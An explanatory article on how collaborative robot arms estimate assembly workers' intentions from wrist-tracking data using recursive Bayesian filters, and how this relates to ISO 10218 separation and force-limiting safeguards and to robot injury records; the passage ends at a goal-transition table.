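# How collaborative robots estimate human intention in unstructured assembly work, and what this does for safety

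## What does it mean for a robot to estimate a worker's intention?

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm that works in the same space as a person, usually with no fence between them. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, they share the space so that they can carry out a previously defined task at the same time. Cobots are weaker, slower and shorter in reach than traditional industrial robots, but also cheaper and easier to move between jobs. A cobot estimates a worker's intention by working out from sensor data what the person is trying to do next or wants from the robot, early enough for the estimate to be useful.

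The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" in its current safety standard for robot installations, though researchers and manufacturers still use it. ISO instead refers to a *collaborative application*, meaning work in which a person and an operating robot share a space. ISO's view is that only a whole application can be collaborative, because the tool, the workpiece and the program matter as much as the arm. For example, a robot that hands over hot metal bolts poses different risks from one that hands over boxes of tissues.

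In a 2024 European survey that EU-OSHA cites, 10% of respondents in industry reported using cobots at their workplace. Most of these cobots do little collaborating, since the robot and the worker either do separate jobs side by side or take turns. The robot then doesn't need to estimate the worker's intention, because a program with fixed steps is enough as long as the worker follows the steps too.

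### Work without a fixed order

Workers do not always like keeping to a fixed sequence. Weiss and Huber (2016), in *User Experience of a Smart Factory Robot*, interviewed five workers on a car-industry assembly line three weeks after a robot arrived at one of the stations. The worker set down a motor block and put the screws in place, the arm tightened them in a programmed sequence, and the worker checked the result. Four of the five complained that the robot determined their work and speed, and four wanted it to be more adaptive. One described waiting for the arm to finish, and another missed the short chats with colleagues that the old pace had allowed. The evidence is thin, since only five people were interviewed and each had spent between 8 and 21 hours at the station. Two of them already found the robot a helpful tool. Still, most of the workers complained about the robot setting their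 work and speed, even though placing and tightening screws is about as orderly as assembly gets.

In unstructured assembly, the worker chooses the order of the steps, may repeat or correct them, and need not tell the robot. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) gave people an IKEA bookcase with 17 parts and 32 connections, showed them how the joints worked and left the order to them. Of the 18 people who finished, 14 followed one of three broad sequences. For example, six joined the long and short boards first, then added the connectors, then the shelves. People who followed the same broad sequence could still differ in detail. Some fixed all the shelves along one side before starting on the other, while others attached each shelf at both ends before picking up the next.

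The 32 connections can be made in more than 24 factorial orders, or about 6 × 10²³, but real people cluster into a few habits. This clustering makes prediction feasible, though the orders people use still vary too much for a single script to cover.

Workers also undo steps they have already completed. In *Assembly101* (2022), a large video dataset of adults assembling children's toys, annotators marked 15.9% of roughly 60,000 assembly segments as mistakes and another 6.7% as corrections. For example, someone puts the cabin on a toy vehicle, finds that the interior no longer fits, and has to take the cabin off again. A robot that marks each step as done and moves on to the next would soon hand over the wrong part.

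The case for estimating a worker's intention rests largely on timing. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of a person who places car parts for a robot to weld. Without a fixed script or an estimate of intention, the robot could wait for a command or wait until its sensors detect the part in position. Both methods let the person work in any order, but the first adds to the person's work and the second makes the robot start late. If the robot can estimate which part is coming and where it will go, it can be ready when the part arrives.

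### Four connectors on a bench

A tabletop task built at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign combines most of these difficulties. Huang, Mun and colleagues modelled it loosely on a job in car production where a person aligns rivets and a robot installs them (*Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks*, 2022).

A person and a robot assemble four waterproof wire connectors. The female halves lie in four marked squares, and the male halves lie in a preparation area. The halves are asymmetrical and fit tightly, so they have to be aligned delicately and then pushed together hard. The person picks up a male half, aligns it with a female half and moves on to another pair while the robot presses the aligned pair together. The person chooses the order, and there are 24 possible orders even when nothing goes wrong. The robot's program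 contains the positions of the squares but not the order.

Assembly can fail if the arm presses slightly off the right spot, or if the table shakes and knocks an aligned half loose. The researchers made failures more likely by adding a small random error to the pushing position. After a failure, the person has to notice the problem, realign the connector if necessary, and lead the arm by hand to the right place for another push. In one trial from 2022, the person worked in the order 2, 3, 1, 4, and the assembly of both 2 and 3 failed at first.

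Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) used the same task in a later study, *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*. They assume that the robot cannot reliably detect a failed push, because robots remain poor at high-quality inspection. They did not test this assumption, and a camera good enough to check the joint would remove part of the problem.

Aligning and repairing require opposite behaviour from the arm, and the researchers give each its own mode. In *coexistence mode*, the person and robot work at the same time without contact, and the arm keeps away from the person's hand. In *cooperation mode*, they work in physical contact. The arm approaches the person's hand and, once the person has hold of it, lets them guide it. If the arm is in the wrong mode, it will either back away from someone who wants to take hold of it or approach someone who does not.

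These names are not standard. In another classification, which EU-OSHA reproduces, "coexistence" means sharing a space but not a task, and "cooperation" means pursuing a common goal through independent tasks. Under these definitions, the connector task counts as cooperation even while the robot keeps its distance.

The robot lacks three pieces of information that it needs to do its share of the work:

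- **Which part the person will handle next.** The order is the person's own and may change halfway through.
- **Whether the person wants contact.** A hand that approaches the gripper may be coming to take hold of it, or may be passing on its way to a connector.
- **Whether a push has failed.** This is a fact about the connector and not about anyone's mind, but since the robot cannot inspect the joint, its only clue is what the person does about it.

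Hierarchical intention tracking, the Illinois group's method, estimates the choice of part and the wish for contact together, as two levels of one intention.

### Intention, action and motion

When a worker carries a connector half left across the bench to a square, the movement of the hand is *motion*, which a camera can measure. Carrying the half to the square is an *action*, a recognisable step in the job that an onlooker can also see. The *intention* is what the worker means to do, such as fit this half to connector 3. Nobody can observe it, so the robot has to infer it. *Motion prediction* means forecasting where the worker's body will be, with or without inferring why.

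Hoffman and colleagues order what a robot might estimate from the most abstract to the most physical. The table lists each level with an example adapted from theirs and a corresponding one from the connector bench.

| Level | Example from the survey | On the connector bench |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy | Each partner takes equal turns | Repair each failure at once, or leave repairs to the end |
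| Activity goal | Attach the red table leg next | Align connector 3 next |
| Spatial goal | Put the tool at the top left | Reach the square that holds connector 3 |
| Trajectory | The path the person will take | The hand's route around the arm |
| Position | Where the hand will be next | The wrist's position a fraction of a second from now |

The survey classifies strategy, activity goal and spatial goal as intention, and trajectory and position as motion. It has a separate category for features of the person that affect the teamwork, such as fatigue, skill or trust in the robot.

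The survey acknowledges that the line between intention and motion is blurred in practice. One system it describes infers the person's goal first and uses it to compute the likely path of the body. Another first classifies the movement, for example as reaching or installing, and infers the goal from that. The distinction still matters for what the robot should do, because even a perfect forecast of the wrist's position over the next half second would not show whether the person wants the robot's arm to come closer.

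Intention is easier to infer in the connector task than it would be on many real workbenches. Each connector has its own square, so where the hand is heading shows which part the person means to work on, and the activity goal and spatial goal become the same. If several operations happened in one spot, or all the parts came from one bin, the hand's destination would reveal much less about what the person intends to do.

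### Belief, and how evidence changes it

A robot cannot observe a worker's intention directly, so its program assigns a probability to each intention it allows for, with the probabilities adding up to 1. This set of probabilities is the robot's *belief*. Many systems update it by Bayesian inference. The *prior* is the belief before a new piece of evidence comes in, and the *likelihood* is how probable that evidence would be if a particular intention were the true one. The program multiplies each intention's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they again add up to 1. These rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*, which is the belief after the evidence.

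Suppose connectors 1 and 2 are on the left of the bench and 3 and 4 are on the right. Before the worker moves, each has a prior of 0.25. Then the hand starts to the left. Assume that a worker bound for a left-hand connector starts this way 80% of the time, and a worker bound for a right-hand one 20% of the time, perhaps to get around the robot's arm. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood gives 0.20 each for connectors 1 and 2 and 0.05 each for connectors 3 and 4. Dividing by their total, 0.50, gives posteriors of 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. The left side is now more likely, but connectors 1 and 2 are still equally likely because nothing in the movement so far distinguishes them. These posteriors become the priors for the next reading.

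Someone has to supply the priors and the likelihoods. The 2025 version of Huang and colleagues' method starts from equal probabilities. Nemlekar and colleagues take both from the record of earlier builders. The prior for a group is its share of all the builders, and the likelihood is the fraction of the group who had done the same things in the same order as the current worker up to that point. Hoffman and colleagues see it as an advantage of Bayesian methods that people can interpret the numbers, but a drawback that the answer depends heavily on the priors and the designer's other modelling choices.

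When the work has many steps, a program that assumes the worker has one unchanging intention can also be slow to register a change. Suppose it treats each reading as independent evidence, and ten readings in a row favour the left side by four to one. Starting from even odds, the odds for the left side are now about a million to one. If the worker finishes there and turns to the right, ten equally clear readings in the other direction will only bring the odds back to even.

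In 2022, Huang and colleagues called this problem *premature convergence*, meaning that the estimate assigns such a high probability to one intention that it is slow to adjust when the intention changes. They attribute it to the common practice of modelling intention as a single, fixed quantity during the task. Their alternative, *intention tracking*, assumes that the intention can change between updates and revises the estimate continuously. They also keep some probability on the connectors the person has already dealt with, because the person may return to any of them after a failed push.

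### What the word "intention" leaves out

Hoffman and colleagues complain in their survey of the field that "intention" means a strategy in some papers and the choice of an object, a preference, a location or even a future path in others. Computer models of the 1990s, which drew on philosophical work about planning, tried to represent false beliefs, long-term plans and intentions that depend on how something else turns out. Most current systems instead pick one item from a short list of goals, positions or strategies.

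A loose definition of intention makes success hard to measure. Researchers can check a motion forecast against where the hand went, but they have no such check for an intention, so they usually measure whether the task went well instead. Even a direct comparison requires someone to decide what the true intention was. When Huang and colleagues plotted their robot's estimates from one trial against the "ground truth", they simplified by labelling the periods when the person was moving between locations as "preparation area", although the person's intention may have varied.

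People also adapt to the robot, so any inference about them quickly goes out of date. The 2025 model assumes that the person sets goals independently of what the robot does, but in the connector task, a person leaves the next connector and returns to the last one because of a bad push by the robot. The method can still follow this change after it begins, because it always allows for a switch, but it doesn't treat a return to the last connector as more likely after a bad push.

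According to the survey, which was published in 2023 and mostly covers systems from the previous three years, most of these systems are limited to narrow domains and predict no further ahead than the next action. One exception is a household system that predicts where objects will be several hours later. The connector robot is more typical. Its list has only six entries (the four connectors, the preparation area and the repair of a failure), so it has no entry for a worker reaching across the bench for a screwdriver.

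## Why is keeping a safe distance not enough?

The connector robot's list of intentions does not include reaching across the bench for a screwdriver, but the arm still must not hurt a worker who does this. Industrial safety rules therefore restrict how the arm may move near a person, whether or not the robot has correctly estimated what the person is trying to do.

The main rules are in ISO 10218, an international standard in two parts. Part 1 is for manufacturers and covers the robot itself. Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build robots into working installations, and covers the whole application. The current edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) applies to hazards from intended use and from misuse that an integrator can reasonably foresee. An integrator can easily foresee workers changing the order of the steps or reaching in to fix a part, and so cannot dismiss these actions as exceptions.

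### Three safeguards that need no guess

ISO sets out three ways to protect a person who shares a space with a working robot.

In *hand-guided control*, the person leads the arm by hand and decides where it goes, so the robot doesn't have to infer their intention.

*Speed and separation monitoring* slows or stops the robot so that it cannot reach a person while still moving. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The arm slows when someone enters the outer zone and stops if they enter the inner one.

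*Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. The limits depend on the body part and on whether the contact is *quasi-static*, where the arm traps the body part, for example against the table, or *transient*, where the arm hits a body part that is free to recoil. Integrators can reduce the risk by rounding edges, enlarging the contact surface or adding soft coverings.

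The 2011 edition of Part 2 contained little of this detail. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the two editions chapter by chapter in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The older edition listed four methods of collaboration in a short section, without explaining how to implement them. The fourth was a monitored stop, which the 2025 edition treats as a general safety function called monitored standstill. ISO supplied the missing detail in 2016 in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, and moved most of it into Part 2 in 2025. The American National Standards Institute's overview, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists new requirements for robots intended for collaborative applications among the main revisions to Part 1.

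The move gave the pieces different legal weight within the standard. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the formula for the separation distance is now in a *normative* annex, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. The contact limits, which cover 29 regions of the body, are in an *informative* annex, which is guidance. In practice integrators can hardly ignore them, because the main text refers to them and requires force and pressure measurements. ISO also now requires a specific assessment of face and head contact, which matters at a bench where people lean in to inspect small parts.

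A robot arm that may touch someone has to move gently enough for the contact to be harmless, so Hartmann and colleagues expect that speed and separation monitoring, or ordinary fencing, will often remain the better choice for fast work. However, a fast arm needs a lot of room.

### How much distance a moving arm needs

The *protective separation distance* is the smallest gap between person and robot that speed and separation monitoring allows at a given moment. It has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the two meet. For a robot that brakes at a constant rate, Bajrami and colleagues give a condition that amounts to this minimum:

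S = v·t + h·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

Here v is the robot's speed, t the reaction time, h the person's speed and a the braking rate. The reaction time runs from the moment the person comes too close until the brakes engage, and includes scanner and controller delays. C allows for measurement error and for the part of the body that may enter the zone before the scanner detects it.

Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², and the allowance is 0.2 m. Bajrami and colleagues use 1.6 m/s for the person's speed, which is the worst-case walking speed in another ISO standard.

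| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v·t | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.15 | 0.15 m |
| h·(t + v/a) | The person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.20) | 0.56 m |
| v²/(2a) | The robot's travel while braking | 1 ÷ 10 | 0.10 m |
| C | Measurement error and late detection | – | 0.20 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | | 1.01 m |

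The assumption that the person walks straight at the robot accounts for 0.56 m of the distance, more than half. A person at an assembly bench usually isn't doing this, but it can't be ruled out from the scanner's data.

Slowing the robot down shortens the required distance only to a limited extent. At 0.5 m/s the distance falls to 0.70 m, and at 0.25 m/s to 0.56 m. Even for an arm that barely moves, it stays above 0.44 m, because the person can still cover 0.24 m during the reaction time and the allowance adds 0.20 m. Doubling the deceleration to 10 m/s² reduces the distance at full speed to 0.80 m, a smaller reduction than halving the speed gives. Bajrami and colleagues point out that the drive train and the load on the workpiece limit how hard a large robot can brake.

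At a robot speed of 1 m/s, each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required separation distance, because the robot and the person both keep moving. If an integrator put a slow camera system for estimating intention into the chain that triggers the stop, the delay could easily add more distance than the estimate saved.

These figures vary with the equipment, but shared assembly remains a problem. Two people working on the same set of connectors would often have their hands within 44 cm of each other. With the values above, a robot relying only on separation would have to stand still whenever a person's hand came that close.

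### The same gap can call for opposite movements

In the connector task, suppose the person's hand is 30 cm from the gripper and coming closer. The robot cannot choose the right response from distance alone, because the response depends on what the person intends to do. The arm should move away (coexistence mode) if the person is on the way to another connector, but come to the hand (cooperation mode) if the person wants to guide it to a failed joint.

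If a hand is equally likely to be 30 cm from the gripper whether or not the person wants to take hold of it, a single reading of 30 cm doesn't change the robot's estimate of the person's intention. A series of readings contains more information. If the hand keeps following the gripper as the gripper moves away, the person probably wants to take hold of it. But a program that draws this conclusion is estimating intention, even if it measures only distance.

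ISO's safeguards do not identify what a person intends either. Separation monitoring would stop the arm when someone comes close, which is safe but leaves the arm blocking a person who wants to pass, or out of reach if the person wants to use it. Hand guiding and force limiting can make contact safe, but neither detects whether the person wants contact at that moment.

A much simpler solution is to let the person call the arm by pressing a pedal or button. This gives the robot a clear signal, and it is probably the better design for a repair that happens once an hour. The arm could also stand still whenever a hand is near, so the person can take hold of the arm or work around it. Both options require some effort from the worker, since signalling is extra work and a stationary arm blocks part of a small bench.

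Inferring the worker's intention therefore helps more with smooth work than with protection, and how much it helps depends on how often the worker switches between wanting contact and wanting space. Half the connectors in the 2022 trial failed at first, but the researchers had deliberately made failures more likely, so workers on a production line would probably switch less often.

### Avoiding a conflict before the robot has to stop

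Suppose the robot is about to press connector 2 when the worker starts to reach for connector 3, right beside it. With separation monitoring alone, the arm slows and stops as the gap closes, then waits for the hand to leave. If the robot estimated early that the worker was heading for connector 3, it could press connector 1 on the other side of the bench instead. The required distance would be the same, but the robot would not have to slow or stop to maintain it.

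Bajrami and colleagues observe that a large protective zone allows the robot to move at high speed but extends into areas where people are only walking past, and each passer-by triggers a stop and a restart. A robot that could tell a passer-by from an approaching co-worker might plan its work better, although it would still have to stop for either if they entered the zone.

Predicting which part a person is reaching for helps only if the robot still has time to respond. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers half a metre in about 0.3 seconds. If the program needs 0.2 seconds of movement to pick out a likely goal, the robot has only about 0.1 seconds left to change course. Evidence from before the reach, such as which parts the person has already fitted, can therefore be more useful than precise measurements of the hand's movement.

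The robot also needs other useful work to switch to. If three connectors are waiting, it can choose another one. If only connector 3 is left, it can use the estimate only to slow down gently instead of braking hard.

Stopping is safe, so avoiding a stop mostly saves time. Fewer stops may also improve safety indirectly, because a machine that stops constantly gives people a reason to bypass its safeguards. ISO includes advice on this problem in a new annex about stations where people load parts by hand. Better estimates of intention could plausibly reduce the temptation to bypass safeguards, but this is a guess.

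### Why one estimate goes stale

If a robot estimates the worker's goal only once, at the start of a movement, it can rely on that estimate only as long as the worker sticks to the plan. Suppose the estimate is correct at first, but there is a 5% chance in each second that the worker changes the plan. The chance that the plan is still the same after ten seconds is then only about 60% (0.95¹⁰), and the robot cannot detect a change if it has stopped monitoring the worker.

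On the connector bench, the worker may leave connector 2 for connector 3, see that the joint at 2 has come loose, and turn back. If the robot still acts on its first estimate, it treats the space around connector 2 as free and may move its arm there just as the worker's hand returns. Separation monitoring should prevent a collision by stopping the robot, but a newer estimate could have avoided the conflict. If the old estimate was that the worker wanted contact, the arm may even approach someone who has gone back to other work.

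However, workers do not change their plans all the time. Corrections were a small share of the work in *Assembly101*, and most of the bookcase builders in Nemlekar and colleagues' study kept to a few habits. For much assembly work, estimating the worker's intention once at the start of each step might be enough. Continuous estimation is most useful when a worker changes plans partway through a step, because the robot is already moving according to the old plan.

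When two goals are almost equally likely, a continuous estimate of intention that updates many times a second can switch back and forth between them. A robot arm that followed every switch would be harder to work beside than one that reacted slightly late. Designers have to decide how much evidence to require before the robot changes course, and requiring more evidence brings back some of the delay that continuous estimation was meant to remove.

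### When the robot guesses wrong

The most serious objection to estimating intention is that it adds a hazard. A robot with a cooperation mode is meant to move towards a person's hand at times, unlike one that stops whenever someone comes near. In *false cooperation detection*, the robot approaches because it wrongly infers that the worker wants contact. The opposite error is mostly a nuisance. The arm backs away from someone who wants to guide it, so the person has to reach further or wait.

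An estimate that is very good by research standards can still be far too unreliable to protect anyone. If a worker reaches past the gripper 200 times in a shift and the robot misreads 2% of those reaches as a request for contact, the arm will make four unwanted approaches.

When a robot arm approaches a worker's hand by mistake, the potential harm depends on what the arm is holding. Even a light arm is much more dangerous with a screwdriver than with a blunt gripper. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments at the German Aerospace Center with a lightweight robot that carried sharp tools such as a screwdriver, a knife or a needle. The researchers drove the tools into soft materials, including lamb tissue and artificial skin. The tools penetrated deeply when collision detection was switched off.

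Using intention to shorten the protective distance would be riskier still, because the full distance is meant to protect a worker who unexpectedly walks towards the robot. In the worked case, a confident estimate that the worker will stay put might seem to justify dropping the 0.56 m for walking, which would leave 0.45 m. If the estimate is wrong and the worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.39 m before the brakes engage. The worker and the robot meet a few hundredths of a second later, with the arm still moving at nearly 0.9 m/s.

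Designers usually keep the safeguard separate from the estimate of intention. The safeguard limits speed, distance and force regardless of the estimate, and the robot uses the estimate only to choose among movements that the safeguard already permits. If the robot wrongly detects that a person intends to cooperate, the result is then a light touch or an unnecessary stop, and the person loses some time or is startled.

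This answer is sound, but it relies heavily on the safeguard. When an arm is meant to approach a person's hands, separation monitoring cannot maintain its full distance, so power and force limiting has to cover every approach the robot might make by mistake. The integrator has to check contact with the actual tool, at the actual speed, and for any part of the body that could be in the way, including the face of someone bending over a connector. If the tool is too sharp or heavy for that contact to be safe, the robot should not approach based on an estimate.

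### What injury records show

Several official and academic analyses of accidents have found no cases caused by a robot misreading human intention. If such errors were already hurting people, we might expect accident records to show it.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a study from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), identified 41 deaths. In 32 of them, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. In 24, someone was doing maintenance on the robot, often unjamming it, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne also describes an earlier investigation into a case where a moulding machine started its cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. Most of the deaths appear to have involved traditional industrial robots. Cutting the power and locking it off would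 do far more to prevent such deaths than estimating what the person intended.

Korean records include less severe accidents. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 cases from 2009 to 2019. In 52% the robot caught or crushed part of the body, and 36% were collisions. About 46% happened during operation, but typically when something had gone wrong, for example when a worker removed a foreign object without properly stopping the machine. Another 43% happened during maintenance.

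Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour by people, such as entering a dangerous area. A safeguard that stopped the robot whenever someone reached in would have worked just as well as one that inferred why they were reaching, even in the accidents where the robot arguably failed to respond to a worker's obvious purpose.

Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) studied the largest set of cases, 1,076 injury claims, in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, and classified 75.7% of them as involving collaboration with a robot. This does not mean that three-quarters of the injuries came from cobots, let alone from cobots that misjudged their partners. The category is broad and includes assembly, material handling, inspection and welding. Welders and related trades were the largest occupational group. About a fifth of all the claims were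 for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, and in 19% the robot had no power at the time.

Each claim in the Ohio data has a description of only one to three sentences. For more than half of the claims, the researchers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied 77 robot accidents from US reports of severe injuries and also called for more detailed accounts. They recommended collision avoidance that detects individual limbs, since finger amputations were among the main injuries from stationary robots. This recommendation concerns where the hand is and does not mention what the person intends.

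The records are therefore weak evidence for or against estimating intention as a safety measure. They don't support the claim that it would have prevented many past injuries, and the many injuries during maintenance suggest that it would not have. They also don't show that acting on such estimates is safe, because few or no robots did so in the years the records cover. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* argues that a standard classification of robot injuries would make cases easier to identify and monitor. Investigators would also need the robot's estimate at the moment of contact and the worker's account of what they were trying to do to tell whether the robot had misread the worker's intention.

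## How does a robot turn a moving hand into a probability for each goal?

On the connector bench, Huang and colleagues filmed the worker with two depth cameras, one above and one at the side, because bodies and arms often block a single camera's view. Software found the worker's joints in each image, and a smoothing filter turned the results into a position for the right wrist 30 times a second. The robot updated the probability of each goal with every new position.

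The simplest version of the calculation estimates only where the hand is heading and leaves out the wish for contact.

### One update, step by step

Let gₜ be the worker's goal at update t, xₜ the wrist's position, and bₜ(g) the probability the robot assigns to the goal being g, given all readings so far. Each update has two steps.

In the *prediction* step, the program allows for a change of goal since the last update. The worker may have come to goal g from any earlier goal g′, including g itself, so the program adds up all the possibilities:

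pₜ(g) = Σ P(gₜ = g | gₜ₋₁ = g′) · bₜ₋₁(g′), summed over every g′

The first factor is the *transition probability*, the chance that a worker with goal g′ at one update has goal g at the next. The formula makes the Markov assumption that the worker's next goal depends only on the present one, not on earlier goals or the path of the hand.

In the *update* step, the program applies Bayes' rule to the new reading:

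bₜ(g) = P(xₜ | gₜ = g, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · pₜ(g) / Z

The first factor is the likelihood. Z is the sum of the same product over all the goals, and dividing by it makes the beliefs add up to 1. The calculation is *recursive*, so the program doesn't have to go back over old evidence, because the last belief already contains what that evidence showed about the goal.

*Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) derives the filter in this form for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. It simplifies the likelihood by letting each reading depend only on the current goal. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) lets each reading depend on the previous position as well.

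The designer still has to supply the likelihoods and the transition probabilities.

### Movements that bring the goal closer

One common likelihood model comes from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer each other's goals by assuming that others act more or less efficiently, then working out which goal would make the observed action sensible. They tested this on people watching animated figures move through simple mazes.

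Liu and colleagues apply it to a person moving between tasks:

P(xₜ | g, xₜ₋₁) ∝ exp(β · V(xₜ, g))

Engineers call this a *Boltzmann model*. V(x, g) is the value of being at x when the goal is g. Liu and colleagues calculate it as γᵈU − c(γ − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), where d is the distance to the goal, U is the reward for reaching it, c is the penalty for each step on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards and penalties. The value rises as the distance shrinks.

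The *rationality parameter* β sets how consistently the model assumes the person chooses good movements. At β = 0, every movement is equally probable whatever the goal, so watching the hand reveals nothing about the goal. When β is large, the model gives nearly all the probability to the best movement.

Suppose a hand is midway between goals A and B and can only step towards one or the other. Each step raises the value for the goal it approaches by 1 and lowers the value for the other by 1. With β = 0.35, a person heading for A steps towards A 67% of the time, and a person heading for B steps towards A 33% of the time, so a step towards A favours A by 2 to 1. With β = 1 it favours A by about 7 to 1, and with β = 2 by about 55 to 1. If β is too high, the robot can treat a single clumsy movement as near-proof of the wrong goal.

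Values of β from different systems can't be compared, because β multiplies a quantity whose units the designer chose. Jain and Argall scored each joystick command by how closely its direction matched the command their software would have given for a particular goal, and fitted β = 0.045 to pilot data. Liu and colleagues fitted β = 1.05 for a related model of which task people choose next. The lower value doesn't mean that the joystick users were less rational.

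### A predicted position with noise around it

Huang and colleagues instead predict where the wrist will be at the next reading if the person is heading for a given goal, and compare the prediction with where it goes:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + f · (G − xₜ) + W, with f = v · Δt / D

G is the position of the goal, v the wrist's average speed over a recent window, Δt the time between readings, and D the distance from the wrist to the goal. The middle term is therefore a step straight towards the goal at the recent speed. W is random noise with a *Gaussian* distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. The positions of the wrist and the goal also have Gaussian distributions, because the cameras are imprecise and the goal is a region rather than a point.

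The predicted position is then also Gaussian. Its mean is (1 − f)·xₜ + f·G, and its variance is (1 − f)²·Σx + f²·ΣG + ΣW, where Σx, ΣG and ΣW are the variances of the wrist position, the goal and the noise. The likelihood is the height of this bell curve at the position the cameras measure next.

A wrist midway between A and B is moving at 0.6 m/s. For the next thirtieth of a second, the model predicts a 2 cm step towards A if A is the goal, or towards B if B is. The cameras then measure a 1.5 cm step towards A, which is 0.5 cm from the prediction for A and 3.5 cm from the prediction for B. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 3 cm, this reading favours A by about 2 to 1. If the standard deviation is 1 cm, it favours A by about 400 to 1. The assumed noise therefore affects how strongly the movement favours one goal over the other, much as β does.

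Huang and colleagues set the noise very high. They assign a variance of 0.05 m² each to the wrist and the goal, and add a noise variance of 0.5 when the wrist moves at 0.2 m/s or more. The standard deviation is then about 74 cm, so the 1.5 cm reading favours A by only about 0.1%.

For a slower wrist, the noise variance for each goal is the square of the wrist's distance to that goal. Suppose the wrist is almost still, 5 cm from A and 40 cm from B. The curve for B is much wider and therefore much lower, and each reading favours A by about 8 to 1 if the same variance applies in all three dimensions. With these settings, the belief depends far more on where the hand lingers than on where it is heading. This suits the connector task, since aligning a tight joint keeps the hand in one place, but a fast reach gives the robot little early warning.

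### Learning how people reach

A program can learn from recordings how people's reaches curve and change speed. In *Human Intention Inference Using Expectation-Maximization Algorithm With Online Model Learning*, Ravichandar and Dani (2016) trained a small neural network on ten reaches by one person. The network takes the target's location and the positions and velocities of the shoulder, elbow, wrist and palm, and predicts how the arm will move next.

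For a new reach, the target is unknown. So is the exact path of the arm, because the camera readings are noisy. *Expectation-maximization* deals with the two unknowns in turn:

1. **Expectation.** The program takes its current guess at the goal as correct and estimates the arm's true path from the readings. It then calculates a score for each candidate goal, which is the expected log-likelihood of the path and the readings if that candidate were the true one.
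2. **Maximization.** The program picks the goal with the highest score, which becomes the guess for the next round.

The second step can either compare the objects on the table one by one or search the whole space for the best location without needing a list of goals. Another procedure adjusts the network during the reach to fit how a new person moves.

Ravichandar and Dani counted a test as a success if the program settled on the right goal within half the time the person took to reach it. They compared their method with one that clusters reaches without using labels.

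| Source of the test reaches | Reaches | Failures, expectation-maximization | Failures, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who supplied the training data | 120 | 12 | 24 |
| Four other people | 134 | 13 | 19 |
| A public video dataset | 20 | 2 | 3 |

A success rate of about 90% is impressive for a network that started from ten reaches by one person, especially since some test reaches approached one object but ended at another. Most of the failed reaches bent away from a straight line. In the first two tests, failed reaches deviated 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as successful ones, by the researchers' measure.

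The test conditions were easier than those at a busy bench. Recordings in the first test ran to roughly 100–125 frames, or three to four seconds, so the program still had plenty of time after seeing half the reach. Processing a frame took 0.05 seconds on average, which is too slow for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second. In a separate test on household activities, expectation-maximization did better than a method with built-in priors after 60% and 80% of the movement, but worse after 20% and 40%, when a robot that has to get out of the way needs the estimate.

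The method also outputs a single best goal rather than a probability for each one, so a robot that should hold back when two goals are nearly tied would need a separate measure of uncertainty. The method assumes the goal stays the same throughout the reach.

### Why a fixed goal fails

Treating the goal as fixed in the recursive filter means setting the probability of the goal changing to zero. The prediction step then leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the program just multiplies the evidence together.

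As an example of premature convergence, suppose there are two goals, A and B, that start out equally likely. The worker heads for A, and each of 100 updates favours A by 2 to 1, so the odds for A reach 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1. The worker then turns to B, and each update favours B by 2 to 1. The first 100 of these only bring the odds back to even, so the filter doesn't rate B as more likely until the 101st. At 30 updates a second that takes 3.4 seconds, and until then the robot's program treats A as the more likely goal.

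Huang and colleagues prevent it with a *transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities of keeping or changing a goal between updates. The worker keeps the same goal with persistence probability κ. The remaining probability is divided equally among the other goals, so with m goals each of them gets (1 − κ)/(m − 1). With two goals and κ = 0.99, the value used on the connector bench, the matrix is:

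| Goal now | A at the next update | B at the next update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.99 |

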